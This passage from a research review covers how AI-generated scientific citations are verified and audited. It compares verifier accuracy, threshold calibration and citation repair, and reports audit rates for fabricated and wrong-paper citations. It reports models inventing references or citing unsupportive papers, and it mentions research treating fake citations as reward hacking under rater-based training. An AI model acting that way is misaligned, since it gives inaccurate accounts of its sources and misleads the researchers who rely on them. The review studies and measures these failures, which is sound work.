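| AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| DeBERTa-NLI and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The last column shows what the agreement would be if every citation on the shorter list of flags were also on the longer one. AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI disagree mainly because one flags four times as many citations as the other. AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o flag similar numbers of citations but mostly different ones, although the uncertainty is large because there are so few flags (95% interval 0.08 to 0.50).

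Agreement on which citations are supported was much higher, at 0.90–0.96, but most of it could arise by chance because all three verifiers accepted most of the citations. Random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would produce agreement of 0.87–0.94 on supported citations, but only 0.05–0.10 on flags. So the verifiers catch some of the same problems, but someone who reviews only one verifier's flags will miss many that another would raise.

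### Do strict verifiers mostly reject good citations?

The team also tested all five verifiers on 208 human-labelled claim-passage pairs from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. Recall is the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

| Verifier | Recall | Specificity | Share of the 300 citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
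| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 4% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | Not in this comparison |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 7% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 0.30 | 0.96 | Not in this comparison |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 18% |

AttrScore-3B rarely rejects a supported claim but accepts almost half of the unsupported ones. On another 802 pairs, its recall was 0.94 and its specificity 0.48. With a different prompt, its recall on those pairs fell to 0.87 and its specificity rose to 0.72, so changing the prompt alone can make a verifier stricter.

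The verifiers differ less in how well they rank claims than in how strict they are. One measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. It was 0.88 for AttrScore-3B, 0.90 for DeBERTa-NLI and 0.87 for GPT-4o. Much of the difference in strictness therefore comes from each verifier's cutoff between supported and unsupported.

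Goo and colleagues attribute most of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict verifiers rejecting good citations. The table seems to fit, because DeBERTa-NLI accepted only a quarter of the supported claims on SciFact. But these error rates can't hold for the agents' answers. Suppose that a share θ of the citations is truly supported, and that a verifier has recall *r* and specificity *s*. It will then flag this share of all citations:

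θ(1 − *r*) + (1 − θ)*s*

DeBERTa-NLI's expected flag rate is 0.75θ + 0.97(1 − θ), where θ is the share of citations that are good. The minimum is 75%, when every citation is good, but the verifier actually flagged 14–18%. For GPT-4o the minimum is 54%, but it flagged 7%.

A standard correction makes the conflict easier to see. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating the true share from *p*, the share that the judge accepts:

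θ = (*p* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

DeBERTa-NLI accepted 82.3% of the 300 citations. Given its error rates on SciFact, the formula gives an estimate of 361% for the share of citations that were supported, which is impossible. The estimate for GPT-4o is 226%.

The correction allows the share of good answers to differ between the labelled data and the new data, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on both. Those rates can differ even when the task is the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge mark two models' answers to the same biology exam questions. The value of *r* + *s* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using error rates measured on one model's answers to correct the other's results can reverse which model appears better. The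 correction divides by *r* + *s* − 1, so errors grow as this value shrinks. For DeBERTa-NLI on SciFact it was 0.22, which makes any error in *p* about four and a half times larger.

SciFact likely differs from the agents' answers for several reasons, though nobody has tested them here. An agent writes its sentences from the passages it cites, so its wording may be closer to the source than a SciFact claim's is. DeBERTa-NLI and AttrScore-3B also read long passages in overlapping windows of 600 characters and accept a claim if any window supports it, so a longer passage gives a claim more chances to pass. Finally, the passage refutes the claim in all 71 unsupported SciFact cases, so specificity on that set measures how well a verifier spots contradictions, while an agent's bad citation may only lack the evidence.

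The explanation could still be right, but that depends on how many of the citations are good, which the verifiers were meant to measure. If 95% of the 300 citations are good, 15 are bad, and at least 38 of DeBERTa-NLI's 53 flags are mistakes. If only 80% are good, 60 are bad, and all 53 flags could be correct. The study has no human labels for these answers. At least one of the three verifiers flagged 62 to 66 of the 300 citations, so people could check all of those with fairly little work. This would show how many flags are right, but not how many bad citations all three verifiers missed.

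### What the verifier gets to read

Verifiers wrongly reject some claims because the text they are given leaves out the evidence. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting each passage to a fixed length inflates the share of claims marked unsupported severalfold. A related problem occurs when the verifier is given only the abstract of the cited paper.

*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with citations that people had made in computer science papers. The benchmark, CiteME, contains 130 excerpts, each with one citation removed. The team showed GPT-4o an excerpt and the paper it originally cited, and asked whether the paper supported the text. GPT-4o accepted 16–17% of the correct citations when it saw only the abstract and 36–38% when it saw the full text. It accepted no wrong citations in either case (precision 1.0).

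GPT-4o rejected one excerpt, in which a technique for bounding mutual information "is known as Variational Information Maximization", on the grounds that the claim could not be inferred from the text provided. The cited paper is called "The IM Algorithm: A variational approach to Information Maximization", and Choi and colleagues blame the small difference in terminology for the rejection.

People also cite papers to credit earlier work. Another excerpt reads "We learn π using behavioral cloning" and cites a 1988 paper about an autonomous vehicle to credit an early use of the method. A 1988 paper can't support a statement about what later authors did, so rejecting the citation is correct under the strict definition of support. The 16–17% therefore combines real mistakes with cases where the judge checked for evidence but the authors had cited the paper for another reason. That makes it a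 poor estimate of how often a verifier would reject good citations in an agent's answer, where citations are usually meant as evidence.

CiteGuard uses an agent to search for the paper an excerpt should cite, rather than judging a given paper. The agent's choice can then be compared with the citation under review. CiteGuard builds on an earlier agent, CiteAgent, which searches titles and abstracts and tries to read the PDFs. CiteGuard can also search the full text of many papers for a phrase and ask for the sentences around the excerpt. With GPT-4o, these additions raised the share of original citations found from 35.4% to 45.1%. With DeepSeek-R1, CiteGuard found 68.1%, close to the 69.2% that people found.

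Full-text search helped most. In a test with the model Kimi-K2, CiteAgent found 36.2% of the citations. This rose to 53.1% with the surrounding context added, 57.7% with full-text search added, and 59.7% with both. Letting the agent read whole papers instead of searching them added another three points but used twice as many tokens. The gains were much smaller outside computer science. On 20 biomedical excerpts, CiteGuard found 28.3% of the citations and CiteAgent found 26.6%.

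These percentages can't be compared directly with the judge's 16–17%, because finding a paper and accepting one are different tasks. If used to check existing citations, CiteGuard would also raise false alarms, because several papers may fit the same gap, so an agent's citation may be good even if it differs from CiteGuard's choice. When human annotators marked every suitable suggestion, the DeepSeek-R1 version's first choice was acceptable in 71.6% of cases.

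### No scorer works best everywhere

In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested whether it works to choose a verifier by picking the one that did best on a published benchmark. They compared eight automatic scorers on 1,610 generated sentences from the four parts of AttributionBench, where people had labelled whether the cited evidence supported each sentence. They also used HAGRID, a separate set of long answers with 2,150 labels.

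The table gives the AUC for three of the scorers, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. MNLI is an entailment model named after the dataset it was trained on. BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents. The last column shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge on a smaller sample.

| Dataset | MNLI | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
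|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| HAGRID | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Not tested |

The MNLI model was the best of the eight automatic scorers on AttributedQA's short claims, but it was close to guessing on LFQA's long answers, where BERTScore did best. A second entailment model, trained on a different dataset, scored 0.72 on LFQA, so the MNLI model's poor result there does not apply to entailment models in general. None of the eight scorers stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on all four AttributionBench datasets.

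Long evidence may be part of the cause. In LFQA the evidence averages 321 words and 14 sentences, compared with 103 words and four sentences in AttributedQA. HAGRID also has long answers, but its evidence is short quotations, and the MNLI model did best there. Doubling the text the model could read didn't help on LFQA, so the difficulty may lie in combining several sentences. Ding and colleagues treat this only as a correlation. Difficulty combining sentences would matter for scientific papers, where the evidence for one claim can be spread over distant sections.

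The audit also tested whether results on some datasets can guide the choice of scorer for another. For each of the four datasets, the team picked the scorer with the best average on the other three and compared it with the best scorer for the dataset left out. On average, the picked scorer's AUC was 0.172 lower. The average gap would have been 0.112 if the team had always used the MNLI model and 0.044 if it had always used MiniCheck. MiniCheck is thus a reasonable default among these eight scorers, but the team needed the labels from all four datasets to identify it. On eight further datasets with 7,336 labelled pairs, four different scorers each came first at least once, and the MNLI model's AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.95.

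A strong general model is more stable but doesn't remove the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 never scored below 0.73, and its lead was clearest on ExpertQA, where no automatic scorer exceeded 0.62. On LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch, it scored below the best automatic scorer. It also cost about 100 times as much. 15% of its test items ended without a usable score, which could inflate its results if those items were hard.

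Agreement between strong models can't replace human labels either. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 separately labelled 160 of the items. Their agreement with each other was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the human labels was only about 0.47. They matched the human labels in 93% and 88% of cases on AttributedQA, but in only 58% and 63% on ExpertQA. Two models can share a mistaken standard, so a panel of model judges may agree and still be wrong.

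Ding and colleagues recommend testing candidate scorers on human-labelled examples from the data they will judge. They measured how well scorers rank individual sentences, but didn't test whether a poor choice of scorer would change the ranking of whole agents. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a citation, so even the scorer with the highest AUC can flag far too many or too few citations if that threshold is badly set.

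### A flagging rule with a target catch rate

Goo and colleagues propose a way to set that threshold so that the rule catches a chosen share of the unsupported citations, even when the verifier is mediocre. The method, called split conformal calibration, works as follows:

1. People label a set of citations, and the *n* unsupported ones become the calibration set.
2. The verifier gives each of these a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim.
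3. The user chooses α, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through. For a 90% catch rate, α = 0.10.
4. Software sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and calculates the rank *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. The *k*-th lowest score becomes the threshold τ.
6. The system flags every new citation that scores τ or less.

With 99 unsupported cases and α = 0.10, *k* = 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. With eight cases, 9 × 0.90 = 8.1 rounds up to 9, but there are only eight scores. No threshold is valid, so the system must flag every citation to meet the 90% target. A 90% target requires at least nine cases, and a 98% target requires at least 49.

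The rule relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the new unsupported citation and the calibration cases is equally likely. The new citation's score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the sorted list. With 99 calibration cases there are 100 places, and in 90 of them the score is at or below the threshold. The rule assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, and the catch rate holds even if the verifier is inaccurate, but a poor verifier flags more good citations.

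The "+ 1" and the rounding up matter when there are few labeled cases. In simulations with 25 calibration cases and a 90% target, a threshold taken directly from the 90th percentile caught 85% of unsupported citations, while the corrected rule caught 92%. With 200 cases, the two caught almost the same share.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so any one threshold can fall short of it. It also doesn't limit the share of unsupported citations among those left unflagged. With 1,000 citations, a 90% catch rate leaves about five unsupported ones unflagged if 50 are unsupported, and about 50 if 500 are.

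### Harder errors defeat the threshold

To get enough labelled cases, the team used QASA, a set of questions about research papers with human-labelled supporting passages. They created unsupported cases by pairing each answer with another passage from the same paper. On held-out QASA data, the rule met its targets almost exactly. On the agents' answers, at a 90% target, it flagged only about 3% of citations for review with OpenScholar's prompts and 6% with PaperQA2's.

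These mismatched passages are easy to reject. The verifier, AttrScore-3B, gave them an average score of 0.20, but it gave the 71 refuted claims in SciFact an average of 0.50. When the team applied the QASA thresholds to the SciFact claims, the catch rate fell far below the target:

| Target | Threshold | Caught in QASA | Caught in SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
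| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

With only 71 cases, the true rate behind the 37% could be anywhere from 26% to 48%, still far below 90%. The formula's guarantee didn't apply to the SciFact claims because they were not exchangeable with the QASA cases. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found a similar problem in a method that removes doubtful claims from answers. When GPT-4 had written the calibration claims and a smaller model wrote the test answers, factuality could fall below its target.

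An agent's real errors probably include both kinds. Citing a paragraph about datasets for claim A would resemble the easy cases. Claim C, which drops a hedge, looks harder to catch because it uses nearly the same words as the passage. Goo and colleagues consider the refuted claims close to the hardest case and expect the real catch rate to lie between the two columns.

The remedy is to calibrate on errors like those the agent makes. Recalibrating on the SciFact claims raised the threshold to 0.83 and restored the 90% catch rate, but the system then flagged about 46% of the citations in the agents' answers, so it saved a reviewer only about half of the work. A better verifier could reduce the number of flags, but changing the threshold cannot separate good and bad citations that receive the same scores.

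For a new system, the team recommends labelling at least 200 flagged citations and using the unsupported ones to set the threshold. That calibration set would leave out unsupported citations that scored too high to be flagged, so the new threshold would again be too low. A random sample of all citations avoids this but requires more labelling. If 5% of the citations are unsupported, people have to label about 2,000 to find 99 unsupported ones.

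### Repairing a flagged citation

A flagged claim may be true and have its evidence in another passage the agent retrieved. Goo and colleagues' system therefore tries to repair the citation before sending the claim to human review. It ranks the other passages with BM25, a search formula that scores passages by shared words and gives rare words more weight. The verifier then checks the top passage. If the verifier accepts it, the system cites that passage instead and leaves the sentence unchanged.

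In one example, an agent wrote that certain attacks are used to identify leaks of sensitive information. The cited passage said only that word embeddings are trained on potentially sensitive data. BM25 found a different passage, about measuring how machine learning models leak information. The verifier accepted it, and the system moved the citation there.

On 1,375 QASA questions, BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time and in the top five 87% of the time. A random choice would have been right 3% of the time. The verifier's scores ranked the right passage first 58% of the time. Among the models that had written the answers, the two Gemma models ranked it first 74–76% of the time and the two Qwen models 51–52%. The best Gemma model's advantage over BM25 came from answers that shared few words with the right passage. In the quarter of answers with the least overlap, it found the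 right passage 53% of the time, compared with 30% for BM25.

The best method for correcting citations also depends on the model that wrote the answer. *CiteFix* (2025) compared six inexpensive methods. Matching on both words and meaning worked best for one model, while a specially trained version of BERTScore worked best for another. The largest gain in accuracy was 15.46% relative to the uncorrected answers.

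Word matching can also find a passage that contradicts the claim. In SciFact, refuting passages shared almost as many words with the claims as supporting ones did. The system relies on the verifier to reject such passages, but at its normal cutoff AttrScore-3B accepted about half of the refuted claims. A repair could therefore replace a citation that lacks evidence with one that contradicts the claim. A stricter verifier for this step would reduce the risk, and rejecting a good repair does little harm because the citation stays flagged.

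The 69% also applies only when one of the passages supports the claim, as was always true in the QASA test. Goo and colleagues found that in the agents' real answers, most of the correctly flagged citations had no supporting passage among those supplied. The system marks these citations as unverified and leaves the sentences for a person to check.

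## What audits of literature-reading agents have found

Most published error rates for agents that read the literature come from verifiers like these, although people did the checking in a few audits. Some audits count errors per citation, while others count a whole request as failed if any of its ten items is wrong.

### Existence and support in biomedical answers

Jeong built the OpenBioRQ benchmark from 12,553 biomedical research questions that appear to be open, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. A language model extracted the questions from papers, trial registries and official lists of research gaps, then rewrote them so that each makes sense by itself. An agent can sometimes pass a question with a known answer by reproducing the expected source without checking it, but an open question has no expected source to reproduce.

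The agents had ten tools for querying biomedical databases, including PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov, and could use them for up to ten rounds before answering. The audit covered the 4,863 identifiers that three open-weight models cited, and it had two stages:

1. Software looked up each identifier and counted it as fabricated only if the database had no record of it.
2. A model read the title and abstract of each record and judged whether they supported the claim fully, partly or not at all.

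An early version of the first stage counted temporary refusals from busy databases as missing records, which inflated the number of fabrications more than tenfold. After the correction, about 35 identifiers (0.7%) had no record. The main judge in the second stage, GLM-5.1, was also one of the models under test, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged the citations again.

| Agent's model | Identifiers that exist | Real citations judged | Full support | Partial support | Wrong paper, GLM-5.1 as judge | Wrong paper, Opus 4.7 as judge |
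|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| All three | 99.3% | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 wrote 72% of the judged citations, so the overall rates mostly reflect that model's performance. The overall wrong-paper rate is 15.9%, but the simple average of the three models' rates is 30.0%. GLM-5.1 did worst at both stages. The published figures imply that it wrote about 3% of the identifiers but roughly two-thirds of the fabricated ones, most of them clinical trial registration numbers. Its second-stage rates are imprecise because they cover only 97 citations.

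The paper gives the share of partly supported citations as 46.7% in its table and 28.1% in its text, but the figures come from different judges. The per-model rows average to 46.7% under GLM-5.1, and an appendix attributes the 28.1% to Opus 4.7, although the main text quotes it next to GLM-5.1's results. The 46.7% therefore belongs with the wrong-paper rate of 15.9%, and the 28.1% belongs with 10.6%. If the two Opus 4.7 figures cover the same citations, Opus 4.7 rated about 61% of them fully supported, compared with 37% for GLM-5.1. The judges disagree much more about whether support is full or partial than about whether the cited paper is wrong.

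Two model judges, Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1, had an agreement score of 0.755 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) on which of 118 sampled citations were to the wrong paper. They agreed less with a human reader, Jeong, who is not a clinician and who judged 50 citations by title and abstract without seeing the models' verdicts. Jeong marked 6 as wrong papers, Opus 4.7 marked 11 and GLM-5.1 marked 18. These counts don't estimate the overall rate, because the sample of 50 favoured citations that the models had rejected or disagreed about. Each model also marked five of Jeong's six, but the agreement scores with Jeong were only 0.51 for Opus 4.7 and 0.29 for GLM-5.1. The models may reject too much, or a reader without medical training may accept papers that merely share the claim's topic. Only experts could settle which, and none has yet checked the verdicts.

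Reading only abstracts could also have made the judges too strict. A second check using the full text of 149 papers found a wrong-paper rate of 16.1%, which suggests the effect is small, but with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 23%.

Under Opus 4.7, citations to trial registrations led to the wrong paper more often (20.3%) than citations to PubMed records (13.0%). The paper reports an overall rate of 10.6% but doesn't explain why the two groups combined give 13.4%, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either rate.

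Citations to the wrong paper were about as common in answers that met the benchmark's requirement for real cited evidence as in answers that didn't. Of the answers that met the requirement but still cited a wrong paper, 73% also had a citation that supported its claim. So a reader who finds one sound citation in an answer has learned little about the others.

The benchmark's own reference answers, which a language model wrote, had a worse problem. Nearly all of the PubMed IDs in them exist, but about 74% of the roughly 360 citations Jeong checked did not support their claims. On a smaller sample, two judges from different model families gave almost the same rate (73.5% and 72.8%). Jeong used these answers only as background when preparing the scoring criteria. Treating them as correct would penalise an agent for citing a better paper.

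### Fabricated and wrong-paper citations

Fabrication is much more common when a model has to cite references from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search, and the share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every bibliographic detail. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites older figures of 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4. The studies used different questions, so these figures don't show a trend, but that difference alone can't explain the gap between them and the 0.7% for agents with search tools.

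*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* examines whether missing knowledge is the only reason models make up citations. Developers often train models on ratings of their answers, and a made-up reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't look it up. If this contributes to fabrication, a search tool helps with the missing knowledge, but training still rewards citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim, because that would satisfy the same rater.

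Whether a citation counts as fabricated or wrong-paper also depends on how an audit defines the two. PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so most made-up numbers in the right range belong to some paper. Such a number passes an existence check, and the support check then counts it as a wrong-paper citation. The vaccine answer that cited an ophthalmology study may be an example, since its text named the right trial. Trial registration numbers have many more gaps, which may be one reason most of the fabrications Jeong detected were of that type. An audit could separate the two errors by checking whether the cited number appeared in anything the agent's tools returned, since a number that didn't would have come from the model's memory.

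Other audits of research agents also found few invented references. *BizSage* (2026) describes a system for business research and compares its citations with those of rival systems. BizSage had no invented references among 894 entries, while InternAgent-1.5 had five and EvoScientist had two. However, about 40% of InternAgent-1.5's valid citations came from unrelated fields. BizSage's developers ran this comparison themselves, and checking whether a citation is on topic is a cruder test than checking whether it supports a claim, but the pattern is the same as in biomedicine.

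*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested newer models as deep-research agents, which search at length and write a report. It asked them to find the papers behind a reference set of calcium-binding measurements. The team checked every unique citation and found no invented ones from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral 3.5 or Edison, a specialised literature agent. The agents still missed many of the papers. On average, Opus 4.8 found 53.7% and GPT-5.5 found 38.9%. When the agents extracted the measurements and their conditions, accuracy averaged 39.9% for Opus 4.8 and 37.1% for GPT-5.5.

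### Answers without a search

An agent with search tools doesn't always use them. On a broad set of 1,969 questions, the three models Jeong tested made no tool calls 20–31% of the time. On 525 harder questions about research priorities, the rate rose to 65% for GLM-5.1 and 62% for DeepSeek-V4 but was only 22% for Qwen3.6. When GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 didn't search, they either declined to answer or answered from memory. Declining can be right when a question is open, but an agent that hasn't searched has little basis for deciding that the literature offers no answer.

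Jeong also tested whether the tools improved the answers. For each question, a model had drafted a checklist of five to eight criteria, such as a fact to mention, an uncertainty to admit or a claim that needs cited evidence. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the weighted points. The test used 657 questions that all three models had failed in an earlier run:

| Model | Passed with tools | Passed without tools |
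|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 26.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 60.8% |

Jeong concludes from overlapping confidence intervals that the tools gave no measurable advantage, but such intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. With 657 questions in each condition, GPT-5.5's gain of 5.9 points would pass a conventional significance test. The conclusion is better supported for GLM-5.1, which scored no better with tools even on the criteria that require cited evidence (17.1% with tools and 19.3% without). These scores are for whole answers. The audit of individual citations did not include GPT-5.5 or the other two leading commercial models in the benchmark, so it can't be used to estimate their wrong-paper rates.

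### Finding a paper and reading the right part of it

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PaperAsk*, tested simpler skills through the web interfaces that researchers use every day. They entered the requests by hand, and people checked every response. A response failed if any requested item was wrong or missing.

| Task | GPT-4o failed | GPT-5 failed | Gemini 2.5 Flash failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the references for 3 papers, by title | 2% | 9% | 3% |
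| The same for 5 papers | 18% | 26% | 13% |
| The same for 10 papers | 98% | 78% | 48% |
| Find all papers on a topic from a given month | 73% | 80% | 68% |
| Judge 3 claims, each about a linked paper | 18% | 12% | 14% |
| The same for 10 claims | 63% | 72% | 54% |

Longer requests are harder to pass under this rule even if a model handles each paper equally well, but that explains only part of the increase. Gemini's 3% failure rate for three papers implies that it got each reference right about 99% of the time. At that rate it would fail about 10% of the requests for ten papers, but it failed 48%. GPT-4o would be expected to fail about 7%, but it failed 98%.

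GPT-5 often returned fewer references than requested. Gemini always returned ten, but in 35% of its responses at least one reference had an invented arXiv number that belonged to a different paper (arXiv is a large preprint server). Wu and colleagues call this fabrication, but an audit that only looked up the numbers would count these references as real.

Another task used 140 papers from seven fields. The model had to give the last sentence of the introduction, the number of figures and tables, and the captions. GPT-5 failed in 73% of cases and Gemini in 91%. The most common mistake was returning text from the abstract instead of the introduction. Some captions came from other web pages, such as a blog post that paraphrased the paper. An agent that takes text from such pages could cite the right paper for words that aren't in it.

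The web service caused many of these errors. When the team gave the models the full text through an API, failures on three claims fell from 12–18% to 1–3%. GPT-5 also reached 88–92% accuracy on the extraction task when it ran as an agent with up to ten tool calls, although responses took three to five times as long. Wu and colleagues found that the web versions often relied on search snippets and opened many unrequested pages. Their results therefore reflect the product at the time of testing more than the limits of the underlying model.

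Having the full text doesn't guarantee that a model finds the right evidence in it. Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Validate Science?*, introduced CLAIM-BENCH, which uses 100 papers on artificial intelligence from 2024. Doctoral students marked the claims in each paper and the passages that support them. Six models then tried to find the same claims and passages. The table shows each model's best results for evidence across three ways of prompting:

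| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Gemini-Exp-1114 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Claims were easier to find, with F1 scores from 0.48 to 0.59. Asking for evidence for one claim at a time, rather than for all the claims together, produced many more pairs of claims and evidence (639 instead of 174 for Claude), but many of the extra pairs were wrong by the students' labels.

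Some of those extra pairs may be valid. The benchmark has just over 300 labelled pairs, or about three per paper, and most papers contain more supporting passages than that. When a second group labelled 30 of the papers, their F1 agreement with the first group was 0.755 for claims but only 0.659 for evidence. The best model's 0.47 is therefore better compared with 0.66 than with a perfect score. Javaji and colleagues tested models from around 2024, so current ones can probably do better, but labelling every valid passage will be difficult in any newer test too.

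### Support in cited reports and summaries

In the comparison of 14 models by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5.4's combination of working links and weak factual support was typical. Results for nine of the models:

| Model | Links that work | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
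| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B produced cited reports for only 30% and 40% of the questions, respectively, so their percentages are based on fewer reports. For all 14 models, the share of questions that yielded a report is a multiple of one-thirtieth. That fits 30 or 60 questions per model better than the 130 in the study's description. If each model was given only 30 or 60 questions, small differences between models are less reliable.

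The team also varied the maximum number of tool calls an agent could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop from 2 to 150 calls is 42 percentage points, though the links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model mixes up facts more easily when combining many sources. The scoring rule could also explain the drop, because a citation must support the uncited sentences before it as well as its own. A longer report with fewer citations per sentence would therefore score worse even if the agent understood its sources equally well. An agent limited to two calls also has few sources to cite, and the study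 doesn't report how many citations each row contains. GPT-5.4's last figure looks like an outlier, since its score had hardly changed between 50 and 100 calls. Opus 4.6's scores decline more smoothly and are probably better evidence that more searching can weaken support.

People checked the citations in Tan, Li and Gahegan (2026), in *SciTrue*, a system that assesses scientific claims against published papers. They compared it with two search-based models on 60 claims such as "School uniforms reduce bullying and misbehaviour." Each system had to use five sources per claim, which gave 300 attributions per system. Two annotators with science degrees opened the sources and answered yes-or-no questions:

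| Question | GPT-4o-search-preview | Perplexity Sonar Pro | SciTrue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the listed authors match the source? | 68.5% | 67.8% | 96.5% |
| Is the source an academic paper? | 48.2% | 43.8% | 94.2% |
| Does the source contain the statement? | 74.8% | 81.0% | 96.7% |
| Does the system handle context and assumptions correctly? | 54.8% | 51.4% | 95.3% |

The third and fourth rows show how often the source contains a statement but the system gets its context wrong, for example by overlooking that a result comes from mice. The form allowed a "yes" on context only if the source contained the statement. So about 27% of GPT-4o's attributions that passed the third question failed the fourth, compared with about 36% of Perplexity's. Checking only whether the statement appears in the source would miss these errors.

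SciTrue's lead is less informative because its makers ran the comparison and wrote the questions around the information it was built to display. It also searches only an index of academic papers, which almost guarantees a high score on the second question. The form could also exaggerate the other systems' errors, because if an annotator couldn't trace a summary to its sources, the software recorded "no" for every later question about that claim. The two annotators agreed 90% of the time, but when Tan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer the same questions for ten claims, its answers correlated only weakly with the annotators'.

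### Which rates can be compared

The table below puts the main results together. Dates refer approximately to the models' release, not to the publication of the audit.

| Audit | Models | Unit | Source type | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong | Three open-weight models, 2026 | One citation | PubMed and trial records | Two models | 0.7% fabricated; 15.9% or 10.6% wrong paper |
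| *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* | 26 models without search, up to 2026 | One response | References from memory | Match with indexed papers | 10.2–98.4% fabricated |
| *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and others, 2026 | One citation | Research papers | The research team | None fabricated by five agents |
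| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2024–25 | One request, with every item correct | Papers on the web | People | 48–98% of ten-reference requests failed |
| Javaji and colleagues | Six models, about 2024 | One passage of evidence | Full text of AI papers | Match with human labels | Best evidence F1 of 0.35–0.47 |
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models, mostly 2025–26 | One claim and its cited page | Web pages | A model | 39–77% supported for the 11 closed models |
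| Tan and colleagues | Two search models from 2024–25, and SciTrue | One attribution | Web pages and papers | Two people | Source contained the statement in 75%, 81% and 97% |

Comparisons within a row are the safest because the questions and the judge stay the same. The fabrication rates in the first three rows are similar enough in meaning to compare roughly. They show that agents with search invent far fewer references than models working from memory, but not how much search helps, because the models and questions also differ.

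GPT-5.4's 52% failure rate on web pages is better compared with the share of biomedical citations that lacked full support (62.6% according to GLM-5.1, roughly 39% according to Opus 4.7) than with the 15.9% wrong-paper rate. A page that supports only part of a claim fails the web test, but partial support doesn't count as a wrong paper. Even the better comparison is inexact, because one judge read abstracts and the other read web pages, and verdicts on the same citations can differ severalfold between verifiers.

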